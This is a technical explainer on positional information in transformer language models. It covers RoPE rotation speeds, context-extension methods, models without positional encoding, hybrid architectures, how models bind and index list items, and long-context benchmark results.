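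To measure this in real models, they wrote prompts with 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. They then swapped blocks of text and checked whether a head's average attention stayed in place (positional) or moved with the block (symbolic). In a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, early heads were mostly positional and later heads were more symbolic. They also scored each rotating pair separately, and found that slowly rotating pairs behaved symbolically while moderately fast pairs behaved positionally. Qwen 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same link between speed and behaviour.

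This agrees with the 2024 study except on the fastest pairs. Barbero and colleagues found that sharp positional heads use these pairs, whereas Urrutia and colleagues found that these pairs often scored high on both measures, a sign of even attention. The measurement may explain part of the difference, because a pair that completes a turn about every six tokens would largely average out over a block of similar length.

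Urrutia and colleagues then tested cause and effect in toy models with one layer and one head, whose rotation speed they set. In the position task, the model had to return the symbol at a given position, and the head learned this only if its pair rotated fast enough. In the retrieval task, the model had to return the number attached to a given symbol, which required a slow pair. At the wrong speed, accuracy also depended on where the answer was in the input. Heads that were too slow for the position task did worst on answers in the middle, while heads that were too fast for the retrieval task did worst on answers near the ends.

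In a third task, a symbol could occur twice, and the model had to return the number attached to its last occurrence. No single rotation speed solved this, but one unrotated pair combined with one rotating pair did, provided the rotation wasn't too fast. The unrotated pair could match the symbol, and the rotating pair could distinguish the later copy from the earlier one. p-RoPE gives a full-sized head the same combination of unrotated and rotating pairs.

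Wu, Du and Peng (2026) intervened in full-sized models in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* and describe two ways a rotary score can fail. A query for "country" may give "France" a higher score than "chair" at one distance and a lower score at another, or a shift of one token may change the score too little for the head to distinguish the two positions. Strong fast pairs make reversals more likely, while weak ones make the head less sensitive to position. They prove that, under certain conditions, at least one of these failures must occur for a given comparison between two keys beyond some context length.

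They then strengthened the fast pairs, weakened them or froze their rotation in selected heads of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, without retraining. They chose the change according to the failure each task seemed most prone to. Accuracy rose in 63% of 49 task settings for Qwen and 65% for Llama, by up to 20 and 25 percentage points respectively. But they tried several strengths per setting and reported the best result on the same examples, so some of the gain comes from selection. The experiment supports the view that fast pairs affect long-context performance, but it is weaker evidence that their diagnosis leads to the right correction.

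### Stretching the angles

Developers usually train a model on moderately long texts first and extend its context afterwards. As with the sine waves, positions beyond the training length produce some angles the model hasn't seen. *CoPE* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3-8B, which has 64 pairs per head and an initial training length of 8,192 tokens, the last 29 pairs never complete a turn within that length. The faster pairs have already gone through every angle many times.

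Pair 45 (counting from 0) shows how this can go wrong. It turns by 0.8 radians over 8,192 tokens, so in training a perfect match in this pair always adds between 0.69 and 1 to the score. Over 32,768 tokens it turns by 3.2 radians, and a perfect match adds about −1. The layers that use this score were never trained on a good match with a negative sign.

Position interpolation divides all the angles by the extension factor, here 4. Position 32,768 then gets the angles that position 8,192 had before, and nothing leaves the trained range. However, nearby positions become harder to distinguish. Before the division, the previous token scored 0.46 below a perfectly aligned current token in the fastest pair, since $\cos 1 = 0.54$. After it, neighbours are a quarter of a radian apart and the gap shrinks to 0.03. A head that picks out the previous token loses most of its signal, so models generally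 need further training to adapt.

Later methods mainly slow the pairs that already rotate slowly. NTK-aware scaling divides the rotation speed of pair $i$ by $4^{2i/(d-2)}$ in this example, which leaves the fastest pair unchanged and slows the slowest by the full factor of 4. YaRN leaves the fast pairs unchanged, divides the speeds of the slow ones by 4 and uses intermediate factors for those in between. It also adjusts the overall scale of the attention scores. Neighbouring tokens stay distinct in the fast pairs, while the slow pairs still lose resolution because the same distance now produces a smaller turn.

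Raising the base has a similar effect, since it slows the slowest pairs most and leaves the fastest unchanged. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) derives an approximate measure of how distinct neighbouring positions remain. Raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 reduces this measure by about 30%, while fourfold interpolation reduces it by 75%. But *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) derives a maximum base as well as a minimum for each context length, because computers store numbers with limited precision. According to its analysis, the maximum becomes a hard barrier beyond about a million tokens.

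Li and colleagues argue that the slow pairs should be faded out rather than stretched. They say that a sharp cut-off between rotating and unrotated pairs, as in p-RoPE, makes the attention score oscillate with distance and creates false peaks far away. Their method, CoPE, therefore reduces the slow rotations gradually. They trained models on 64,000-token texts and tested them on 256,000. On summarisation, CoPE scored 32.4, ordinary RoPE 9.1 and the sharp cut-off 8.6. On question answering, the scores were 19.1, 7.9 and 9.2. The comparison probably overstates CoPE's advantage, because the RoPE model already did poorly at 64,000 tokens, a length it was trained on, where its summarisation score was 11.1, down from 29.2 at 8,000.

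### What recent open-weight models use

Most open-weight models keep RoPE and adjust its rotation speeds. *Position Encoding in Transformers* lists a base of 500,000 for all sizes of Llama 3 and a raised base for Code Llama. According to Li and colleagues, Qwen3's developers raised the base during long-context training and used YaRN to extend the context further at test time.

Gemma 4 uses two versions of RoPE. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* lists 60 layers in the 31-billion-parameter model. Fifty are local layers, which use sliding-window attention over the most recent 1,024 tokens, and ten are global layers, which can attend to the whole context of up to 256,000 tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that the local layers use ordinary RoPE with a base of 10,000, while the global layers use p-RoPE with $p = 0.25$ and a base of one million.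 *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) explains that only the fastest quarter of the pairs in a global layer rotates. By the formula for $\omega_i$, even the slowest of these completes a turn in about 200 tokens, so longer texts produce no new angles in the rotating pairs.

In Barbero and colleagues' test, $p = 0.25$ did worse than ordinary RoPE, but they applied it in every layer. Gemma 4 uses it only in the global layers, and its local layers keep the full set of rotations for precise order nearby. Saving memory is another reason to rotate only a quarter of each key. In most Gemma 4 models the global layers reuse keys as values, and the three quarters of a key that don't rotate can be stored once and serve as both. If a full key or value takes 1 unit of storage, the total falls from 2 units to 1.25, which matches the 37.5% saving that Google DeepMind reports.

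On a retrieval test with 128,000 tokens, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 66.4, against 13.5 for the largest Gemma 3. The two generations differ in much more than their positional encoding, including a new thinking mode, so the improvement can't be credited to p-RoPE. Three quarters of the pairs in Gemma 4's global layers carry no positional signal, and some hybrid models remove the encoding from whole layers.

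## Position without a positional encoding

A transformer that generates text without a positional encoding (NoPE) still has a causal mask, so the first token can attend only to itself, while the tenth can attend to ten tokens, including itself. Attention can turn this difference into a signal for position.

### Position from the causal mask

Suppose every text starts with the same marker, and one attention head gives all visible tokens the same score. At position $i$, softmax gives each of the $i$ visible tokens a weight of $1/i$. If the head's value is 1 for the marker and 0 for every other token, its output is $1/i$, which is 0.25 at position 4 and 0.1 at position 10. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi et al., 2023) proves that the first layer of a model with no positional encoding (NoPE) can compute $1/i$ this way and then convert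 it to $i$ in its feed-forward step.

A head in a later layer can use these positions to compute distance. If the query at position $t$ contains the entries $(1, -t)$ and the key at position $j$ contains $(j, 1)$, their dot product is $j - t$, which is ALiBi's distance penalty with a slope of 1.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The signal also fades quickly, with the head's output falling by 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 but by only 0.000001 between positions 1,000 and 1,001. The marker also has to differ from the other tokens. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) proved that a NoPE model computes the same vector at every position if all its tokens are identical, because the average of identical values doesn't depend on how many there are. One word repeated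 1,024 times, the prompt that revealed a position signal in GPT-2, would therefore reveal none in a NoPE model without a marker in front.

### What early NoPE models encoded

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on English text. Perplexity was 13.10 with NoPE, 13.05 with a learned table, 12.93 with sine waves and 12.51 with ALiBi. They then trained a small neural network on each layer's vectors to predict a token's position. On the NoPE model, it did no better than chance at the first layer, but by the middle layers it did about as well as on the model with a learned table. Its predictions became less precise later in the text, as expected from a signal like $1/i$.

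To test whether the model used order, they picked a random token and shuffled everything before it. The average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11, so the model evidently depends on order, although this doesn't show that it uses the absolute positions the probe recovered. They also trained models without a causal mask to fill in missing words. These models reached a perplexity of about 4 with a positional encoding and 147 without one.

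A NoPE model has some information about position even before training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan et al., 2023) showed that when an untrained network is fed random vectors, each token's position can be predicted from the network's output. Attention in such a network is nearly uniform, so the attention output at position $i$ is roughly an average of $i$ unrelated vectors, and the variance of its entries shrinks in proportion to $1/i$. In a trained NoPE model, the lowest layer still followed this pattern closely, while higher layers departed from it.

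In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) proposed that the similarity between neighbouring tokens' outputs also carries information about position. Attention averages almost the same set of vectors for two nearby tokens, so their outputs point in similar directions. In most layers of their small trained models, this similarity followed token order more reliably than variance did. But their inputs were only about 20 tokens long.

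Studies differ on how much a model loses by training with NoPE. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reports that a NoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters did about as well as a RoPE model on texts up to the training length of 2,048 tokens. Gelberg and colleagues trained models half that size and got a perplexity of 23.8 with NoPE and 21.7 with RoPE. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) reports that NoPE models did poorly on a task that requires an induction head, even after an extensive search for better training settings.

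### Recency from overlapping windows

Many recent models are hybrids, which combine global attention layers with layers that need less computation and mostly carry recent information. Some of the latter use sliding-window attention. Others are gated linear layers, which store earlier text in a fixed-size state whose old contents fade as new tokens arrive. In some hybrids, the global layers have no positional encoding. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) explains how these global layers can still favour nearby tokens.

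Take a window of $w = 64$ tokens and suppose, as in an untrained model, that attention is uniform and the values are unrelated vectors of equal length. Each output is then the average of 64 vectors, and two tokens that stand 10 positions apart have 54 of them in common. Unrelated vectors with many entries are almost at right angles, so only the shared ones add much to the dot product. The cosine similarity of the two outputs is therefore about 54/64, or 0.84. For a distance of $d$ tokens,

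$$c_{\text{window}}(d) \approx 1 - \frac{d}{w}$$

until the windows no longer overlap, after which it is about zero.

A global head at position $i$ averages all $i$ vectors so far. The token $d$ places earlier averaged $i-d$ vectors, all of which the later average also includes. Dividing the shared part by the lengths of the two averages gives

$$c_{\text{global}}(d) \approx \frac{i-d}{\sqrt{i\,(i-d)}} = \sqrt{1-\frac{d}{i}}$$

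At position 1,000, the similarity to the token 10 places back is 0.995. A high value is no help if all the other tokens have nearly the same one, so the table compares a token 10 places back with one 40 places back:

| Position | Window of 64, 10 back | Window of 64, 40 back | Global, 10 back | Global, 40 back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.844 | 0.375 | 0.949 | 0.775 |
| 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.375 | 0.995 | 0.980 |
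| 10,000 | 0.844 | 0.375 | 0.9995 | 0.9980 |
| 100,000 | 0.844 | 0.375 | 0.99995 | 0.99980 |

With the window, the two similarities differ by 0.47 at every position. With global averaging, the difference shrinks from 0.17 at position 100 to 0.0015 at position 10,000. Gated linear layers, like the window, give similarities that don't depend on the length of the text. If a layer keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of its old state at each step, the similarity at distance $d$ is about $\lambda^d$, which is 0.82 for $\lambda = 0.98$ and $d = 10$.

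A global NoPE layer can favour recent tokens only if this similarity affects its attention scores. Without a positional encoding, the score for two token vectors $x$ and $y$ is $x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, y$ before scaling, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices. If $W_Q^\top W_K$ were the identity matrix, the score would be the plain dot product, and similar vectors would score highest. When the matrices are random, as they are before training, $W_Q^\top W_K$ is zero on average and the scores don't generally favour recent tokens. The theory therefore predicts that the residual stream contains information about recency from the start, but that the scores reflect it only after training.

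Dawes and colleagues tested this in models with 120 million and 350 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The models alternated sliding-window layers, with windows of 64 to 4,096 tokens, and global NoPE layers. Before training, the output of a window layer had the same similarity profile early and late in the text, while the profile of a global layer flattened as the text went on. During training, the similarity between nearby tokens in the residual stream grew stronger. The attention scores in the global layers at first depended little on distance, but a preference for recent tokens emerged early in training. The results were much the same at both sizes, and in hybrids that replaced the window layers with a gated linear layer called KDA.

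Nearby words in ordinary text often share a topic, which could also make their vectors similar. When the models were given random tokens to check this, nearby positions still had more similar vectors, though the effect on the scores was less consistent than in natural text.

Smaller windows gave lower loss, even though they require less computation. This was most striking in models whose window layers also lacked RoPE, so that no layer had a positional encoding. These models trained well with small windows but failed to learn language effectively with large ones. Dawes and colleagues suggest that large windows made the recency signal too weak to use. But window size also changes what a layer can read, and they acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recency. A more direct test would remove the similarity between nearby tokens in a trained model and measure the effect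 on its predictions.

Dawes and colleagues recount that Puvvada and colleagues probed models for absolute position in 2025. The probes could predict it in models where every layer used global NoPE attention, but not in hybrids with sliding windows. A global layer in a hybrid could still compute $1/i$ from a start marker, so the architecture doesn't force this result. Perhaps hybrids gain little in training from developing that signal, because the windows already supply a clearer one.

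### Removing RoPE after pretraining

A model can also use RoPE for most of its training and then drop it. In this method, which Gelberg and colleagues call DroPE, they delete the rotations from every layer and continue training briefly at the original text length. The causal mask is then an ordinary transformer's only source of information about order. With the rotations gone, longer texts can't produce unfamiliar rotation angles that would need rescaling.

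RoPE is still useful early in training because NoPE models are slow to develop position-dependent attention. Their token vectors start out close together, which makes attention almost uniform, and uniform averaging keeps the vectors alike in the next layer. As a result, the gradients that would create, for example, a previous-token head are small. From the first training step, RoPE's rotations make attention scores depend on the distance between tokens.

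Gelberg and colleagues removed RoPE at different points in a 16,000-step run of a model with half a billion parameters:

| RoPE removed | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| Before training (NoPE throughout) | 23.77 |
| After 8,000 steps | 22.42 |
| After 14,000 steps | 21.73 |
| Never | 21.72 |

They then hid four numbers, each with its own label, in texts twice as long as those in training and asked for one of them. The model with RoPE removed after 14,000 steps found the right number 41.6% of the time, compared with 36.2% for the model that used NoPE throughout. Keeping RoPE and rescaling its angles gave a success rate of 19.4% with NTK-aware scaling and 0.5% with YaRN.

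DroPE also worked on existing models. SmolLM, an open model with 360 million parameters, regained over 95% of its original performance after fewer than 5 billion tokens of further training. On texts eight times its training length, it found a single hidden number 52% of the time, compared with 12% for YaRN. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters averaged 26.1 across three long-text tasks with DroPE and 21.9 with the best rescaling method.

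These comparisons favour DroPE in some respects. SmolLM got at least 30 billion tokens of further training with DroPE but none with rescaled angles. DroPE also needed an adjustment for longer texts, because softmax spreads its weight over more tokens. Gelberg and colleagues multiplied the attention scores by a factor tuned on held-out texts of the target length, so they needed long texts for tuning, though not for training. Over all the tasks in LongBench, a collection of long-text tests, DroPE scored only slightly higher than YaRN, 13.8 to 13.1. On one set of multi-step questions with texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, YaRN scored 19.7 and DroPE 6.1.

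Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a fairer test at a larger scale. It has three gated linear layers for every attention layer. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the same model to long texts with each method and compared the results on RULER, a long-context benchmark. Olmo 3 is a similar model with sliding windows in place of the gated linear layers.

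| Model and method | 4k tokens | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 86.2 | **85.0** |

DroPE was slightly worse up to 16,000 tokens and clearly better at 64,000. Merrill and colleagues suggest that DroPE suits hybrids because the gated linear layers already provide information about position. They didn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with what Dawes and colleagues found in their smaller hybrids.

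### Why hybrids keep both kinds of layer

Some large models also use NoPE. Kimi K3 combines global NoPE layers with KDA, and *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) lists Jamba as another hybrid without RoPE in its global layers. Gemma 4 uses p-RoPE, which applies rotary encoding to only some of the dimensions.

Liu and colleagues trained models that mixed NoPE heads with other kinds of heads in the same layer, to see what each kind contributes. They hid a piece of information in a text and checked whether it was among the 64 tokens to which a head attended most. NoPE heads had it in their top 64 more often than RoPE heads did, but they also spread their attention more widely and so picked up more irrelevant text. Adding random noise to the NoPE heads damaged performance less than adding it to the RoPE, sliding-window or gated linear heads. In mixtures of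 RoPE and NoPE, three RoPE heads for each NoPE head usually worked best.

The best window size depended on the stage of training. After training on 4,000-token texts, hybrids with short windows performed best on longer inputs. Dawes and colleagues had similarly found the lowest loss with small windows. But after further training on 32,000-token texts, hybrids with 128-token windows performed worse than those with gated linear layers. Most of the change in the query and key weights had occurred in the window layers, which could not attend to distant text. Widening the windows to 2,048 tokens for this stage improved the results.

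### Knowing recency but not place

A model that relies on recency alone can favour a token 10 places back over one 40 places back without representing whether the current token is near the start or the end of the text. Renumbering the positions in a sentence therefore can't disrupt such a model as it disrupted GPT-2. But the model has no direct way to find the 500th token or to determine how much text it has processed.

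At long range, similarity to the current token no longer indicates how far back a token is. In the calculation for a 64-token window, tokens 100 and 5,000 places back both have a similarity of zero. Stacking layers extends the range, because each layer averages vectors that already contain information from earlier tokens, but the signal still weakens with distance. At short range, the similarities are too close together to identify exact neighbours, at 0.98 for one place back and 0.97 for two. Similarity also depends on content, so a distant passage on the same subject may resemble the current token more than an unrelated one nearby.

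RoPE inside the windows can provide the exact order of nearby tokens, which is one reason to keep it there. It can't directly compare two events that are both thousands of tokens back, so a hybrid needs some other record of their order, such as a representation of item index, to tell which came first.

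## Order among items: which came first, next and last

A model that reads "Ann has the pear, Bob has the plum, Cal has the fig" and then "What does Bob have?" must work out which fruit goes with which name, which researchers call binding. One way is to match items by index, since Bob is the second person and the plum is the second fruit. The model could use the same kind of index to work out which of two distant events came first.

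### Three ways to find the plum

By the time the model has processed "plum", attention has copied information about Bob into that token's residual stream, which now holds both the fruit and a label for its group. When the model processes the question, it forms a matching label at the last token. This label works as a pointer to the one stored with the fruit, which works as an address, and attention uses the match to retrieve the fruit. Prakash and colleagues named this pattern a "lookback" in 2025.

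Early evidence suggested that the pointer is an index. Dai and colleagues found a direction in Llama2-7B that orders boxes by index, and shifting a vector along it made the model answer with a later item. Index alone also explained how models answered in the 2025 lookback study, but the texts in that study had only two or three groups. In studies with seven groups, index predicted the answers much less accurately.

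In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested longer lists and found that models combine three kinds of pointer. For the question about Bob, a positional pointer holds the index of his group, 2, and the model returns the fruit in that group. A lexical pointer holds the name "Bob", and the model returns the fruit from the group that contains it. A reflexive pointer leads directly to the token "plum", regardless of its group's index or owner.

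The reflexive pointer is useful for the reverse question, "Who has the plum?", because the causal mask prevents tokens from receiving information from later ones. "Bob" comes before "plum" in the text, so the vector at "Bob" can't contain anything about the plum, and searching for a name labelled "plum" would find nothing. But the token "plum" can store a pointer back to "Bob". The model copies this pointer to the word "plum" in the question and then to the last token, where it uses the pointer to find "Bob".

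### Making the pointers disagree

In ordinary text all three pointers lead to the same fruit, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore patched activations between pairs of texts in which the pointers lead to different items. With a fourth person added to the example, a pair could look like this:

| | Text | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
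| Original | Ann has the pear, Bob has the plum, Cal has the fig, Dan has the lime. | What does Dan have? | lime |
| Source of the patch | Bob has the pear, Ann has the fig, Cal has the plum, Dan has the lime. | What does Ann have? | fig |

The experimenters run the model on the second text, copy the last token's vector at a middle layer, and paste it into the run on the original text. In the second text, Ann is in group 2 and has the fig. If the copied vector holds the index 2, the model should answer "plum", the second fruit in the original. If it holds the name "Ann", the answer should be "pear", and if it holds a pointer to the fig, the answer should be "fig". If it holds none of these, the answer should stay "lime".

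The answer "fig" is ambiguous, because the patch might have copied the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used source texts whose answer didn't appear in the original text, as if Ann had a kiwi in the source. When they patched at the usual layer, the model did not give the absent answer, as expected if the vector held a pointer to an item the original text didn't contain. When they patched one layer later, the model did give it, so by that layer the model had already looked up the answer.

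They also blocked attention between chosen tokens in Gemma 2 2B. For questions like "Who has the plum?", they stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier copy and to the token after that copy. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6%. When a lexical pointer was enough to answer the question, accuracy was still 90% even after they stopped the word in the question from attending to any of the listed items in every layer. This fits the proposed mechanisms, since the question already contains the name that a lexical pointer needs, while a reflexive pointer has to come from the list.

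### The index blurs in the middle of a list

The patching experiments covered nine Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, the positional pointer almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. For groups in the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in Gemma 2 2B.

The model relied instead on the other two pointers there, and how much it used each depended on the answer's position in its group. One task used groups of three items, such as "John performed rock music on the piano". The reflexive pointer mattered most when the answer was the first item, "John", and the lexical pointer mattered most when it was the last, "piano". The model used both when the answer was the middle item, "rock".

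Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions but came from groups close to the copied index, so the model evidently represented the index only roughly. With lists of 3 to 20 groups, the positional pointer stayed reliable at both ends and got weaker in the middle as the list grew. Similarly, linear probes easily distinguished the first and last groups from the rest, but the vectors for middle groups overlapped, especially in long lists. In the Qwen2.5 family, the positional pointer was stronger in larger models.

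An imprecise positional pointer does little harm when another pointer is precise. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional pointer agree with either the lexical or the reflexive pointer, the model consistently gave the right answer. After they removed the items that those two pointers led to, the model relied on the positional pointer alone, and its answers scattered around the right group. The same imprecision could matter for a question such as "What did the seventh person have?", which contains no name to search for.

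### How well the combined model predicts behaviour

To test whether these three pointers are enough, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for the score of each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead to. The first term is a bell curve around $i_P$ whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The last two terms each raise the score of one group. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the first term boosts a group next to $i_P$ by 14% as much as $i_P$ itself, and with $\sigma = 3$ by 95% as much.

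For each of the 8,000 combinations of the three indices in a list of 20 groups, they ran 150 interventions on Gemma 2 2B and averaged the resulting probabilities. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and split the rest between tuning and testing. The table gives the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities, where 1 means they are identical:

| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Middle | Last |
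|---|---|---|---|
| All three pointers | **0.95** | **0.96** | **0.94** |
| Sharp index instead of a bell curve | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional pointer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical pointer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Sharp index only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The older theory, which uses only a sharp index, does worse than giving every group equal probability, because it puts all the probability on one group and is often wrong. The full formula's average of 0.95 measures how similar two probability distributions are, not the share of answers it predicts correctly. That average comes from runs in which the pointers were forced to disagree. The formula gave similar results when fitted to a second task and to a Qwen2.5 model.

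### Position bias in long inputs

Models' weakness on middle items resembles an effect already seen in much longer texts. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) gave models several documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. The models of the time generally did best when the document was near the beginning or the end.

Models have since improved greatly at the simplest version of this task, which hides one distinctive sentence in a long irrelevant text. Most current models score above 98% on it, according to the *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), so the developers of Sabiá-4, a family of Brazilian language models, switched to harder tests.

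The causal mask can explain part of the advantage for early text. Suppose a text has three tokens, every head spreads its attention evenly, and nothing else affects the vectors. After one layer, the first token's vector contains only the first token, the second's is half first token and half second, and the third's is an equal mix of all three. After another layer of averaging, the third token's vector is 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. Real models have a residual stream and learn uneven attention, so they can counteract this effect. Text near the end also has an advantage, because sliding windows and other local layers mainly carry recent information. A head that rotates too slowly can also weaken the middle, as in Urrutia and colleagues' toy model.

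Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest a further explanation based on binding. They put filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups of a list, with up to 500 tokens in each gap. The mix of pointers in Gemma 2 2B changed little at first, even when the text became ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical pointer lost influence and the positional pointer became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. With the lexical pointer also weaker, a model would have trouble retrieving those items. This only loosely matches *Lost in the Middle*, because the loss of positional information covered most of the first half of the list and was milder in the second.

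### Asking for the i-th of several similar items

A model can fail on a long text because it doesn't find the relevant passage, or because it finds several candidates and picks the wrong one. The hidden-sentence test mostly measures the first kind of failure, since nothing else in the text resembles the target. The Multi-Round Co-reference Resolution (MRCR) test adds similar passages that the model could confuse with the target.

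*TrajLong* (2026) describes MRCR as a test that gives the model a long conversation with repeated requests on similar topics and in similar formats. For example, a user might ask for a poem about penguins eight times, with other requests in between, and then ask the model to reproduce the third penguin poem. The test has versions with two, four or eight competing items, or "needles". A model that found all eight poems but had no information about their order would pick the right one one time in eight on average.

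The phrase "poem about penguins" fits all eight candidates equally well, so matching words can't identify the right one. In the terms of *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh et al.), a lexical pointer would lead to all eight, and the model would need an index or some other record of order. This is an extrapolation, because the paper used only lists in which every item was different.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) traces the task to Reid and colleagues. It later became the basis of the benchmark *Michelangelo* (2024) and of OpenAI's 2025 version. Google also has its own version. Scores on different versions aren't comparable, and Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) warned of this after finding that developers had used different versions for different models. The table lists published results with eight needles, taken from OpenAI's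 *GPT-6 Astra*, from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) for GPT-5.4, and from Google DeepMind's model cards *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

| Version of the test | Model | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, v2 | GPT-6 Astra | 256,000–512,000 | 100.0% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 512,000–1 million | 96.3% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 256,000–512,000 | 91.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000–1 million | 73.8% |
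| | GPT-5.4 | 512,000–1 million | 36.6% |
| Google, v2 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 128,000 (average) | 97.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra | 128,000 (average) | 93.5% |
| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 128,000 (average) | 91.8% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 128,000 (average) | 81.5% |
| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1 million | 54.0% |

OpenAI's best score at the longest lengths rose from 36.6% with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, to 96.3% with GPT-6 Astra, released that September. Picking one of eight similar items is now nearly solved for the strongest model, even in texts of up to a million tokens.

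Length still matters for other models. Gemini 3.6 Flash's score fell from 91.8% to 54.0% as the text grew from 128,000 to one million tokens, although the number of competing items stayed at eight. The extra text could have made the items harder to find or their order harder to recover, and we can't tell which from a single score.

The scores also don't establish that a model has a precise internal index. OpenAI reports the best result across effort settings, and a model that writes intermediate steps could list the candidates one by one before choosing.

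### Asking for the latest of many values

Many records change over time, and usually only the newest entry matters. A patient's blood pressure might appear as 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. If someone asks for the current value, the answer is 125, but the two older readings have the same form. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older information disrupts the recall of newer information.

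*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tests models on such updates. The text listed values for 46 keys, such as "visual art: Braque; tools: hook remover; visual art: Pollock". Each key received between 3 and 400 values in turn, randomly mixed with the updates for other keys. The model was then asked for the current value of every key, meaning the last one listed, so the instruction specified where each answer was relative to the other entries.

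Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Medium-sized and large models started with perfect accuracy. At 400 updates, the largest models still did relatively well, while accuracy had dropped to zero for all but one of the medium-sized models. When the updates came in a fixed sequence instead of a random mix, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then collapsed.

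A simple calculation shows how competition in attention could produce a similar curve. Suppose a head looks for "blood pressure" and scores the newest reading 3 points higher than each older one. With $N$ readings, softmax gives the newest a weight of $e^3/(e^3 + N - 1)$:

| Number of readings | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the newest | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

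Each doubling takes away 14 to 18 points, even though the newest reading always has the highest score. A model could avoid this loss with a larger gap between scores. Wang and Sun measured only answers, so they can't confirm that attention fails in this way.

*Learning to Forget* (2026) gives a related explanation, which is that standard attention includes every stored token in every computation and has no mechanism for selectively suppressing outdated ones. The model also cannot mark an old reading as outdated, because it computed the vector for "120" before "125" arrived, and the causal mask stops later tokens from changing that vector. The paper proposes a remedy modelled on how sleep consolidates memory.

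More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a second experiment with a fixed input length. All 46 keys received 125 or 350 values each, and only the number of keys in the question varied. Llama 4 Maverick was right nearly 100% of the time when asked about two keys and less than 5% of the time when asked about all 46, a drop that length alone can't explain.

Wang and Sun attribute the drop to interference, but the number of outdated values per key stayed the same. With two keys in the question, the model could pick the newest value from a long series of old ones almost every time. The experiment changed how many answers the model had to track and produce, so it is better evidence of a limit on handling many such searches at once than of harm from the old values themselves.

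Longer values made the task harder too. With 20 updates per key, lengthening each value from one word to ten pushed every model below 40%.

Among the open models, size predicted resistance to interference, but advertised context length did not. Size and context length together explained only 26% of the differences between models. Telling models to forget earlier values or focus on recent ones hardly helped.

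Wang and Sun conclude that the limit is inherent in transformers, but their evidence doesn't go that far. They tested models available by mid-2025 and left reasoning models out of the statistical analysis of size because most tests of those models took too long to finish. The later gains on MRCR don't settle whether the limit is inherent, since eight competitors are far fewer than 400.

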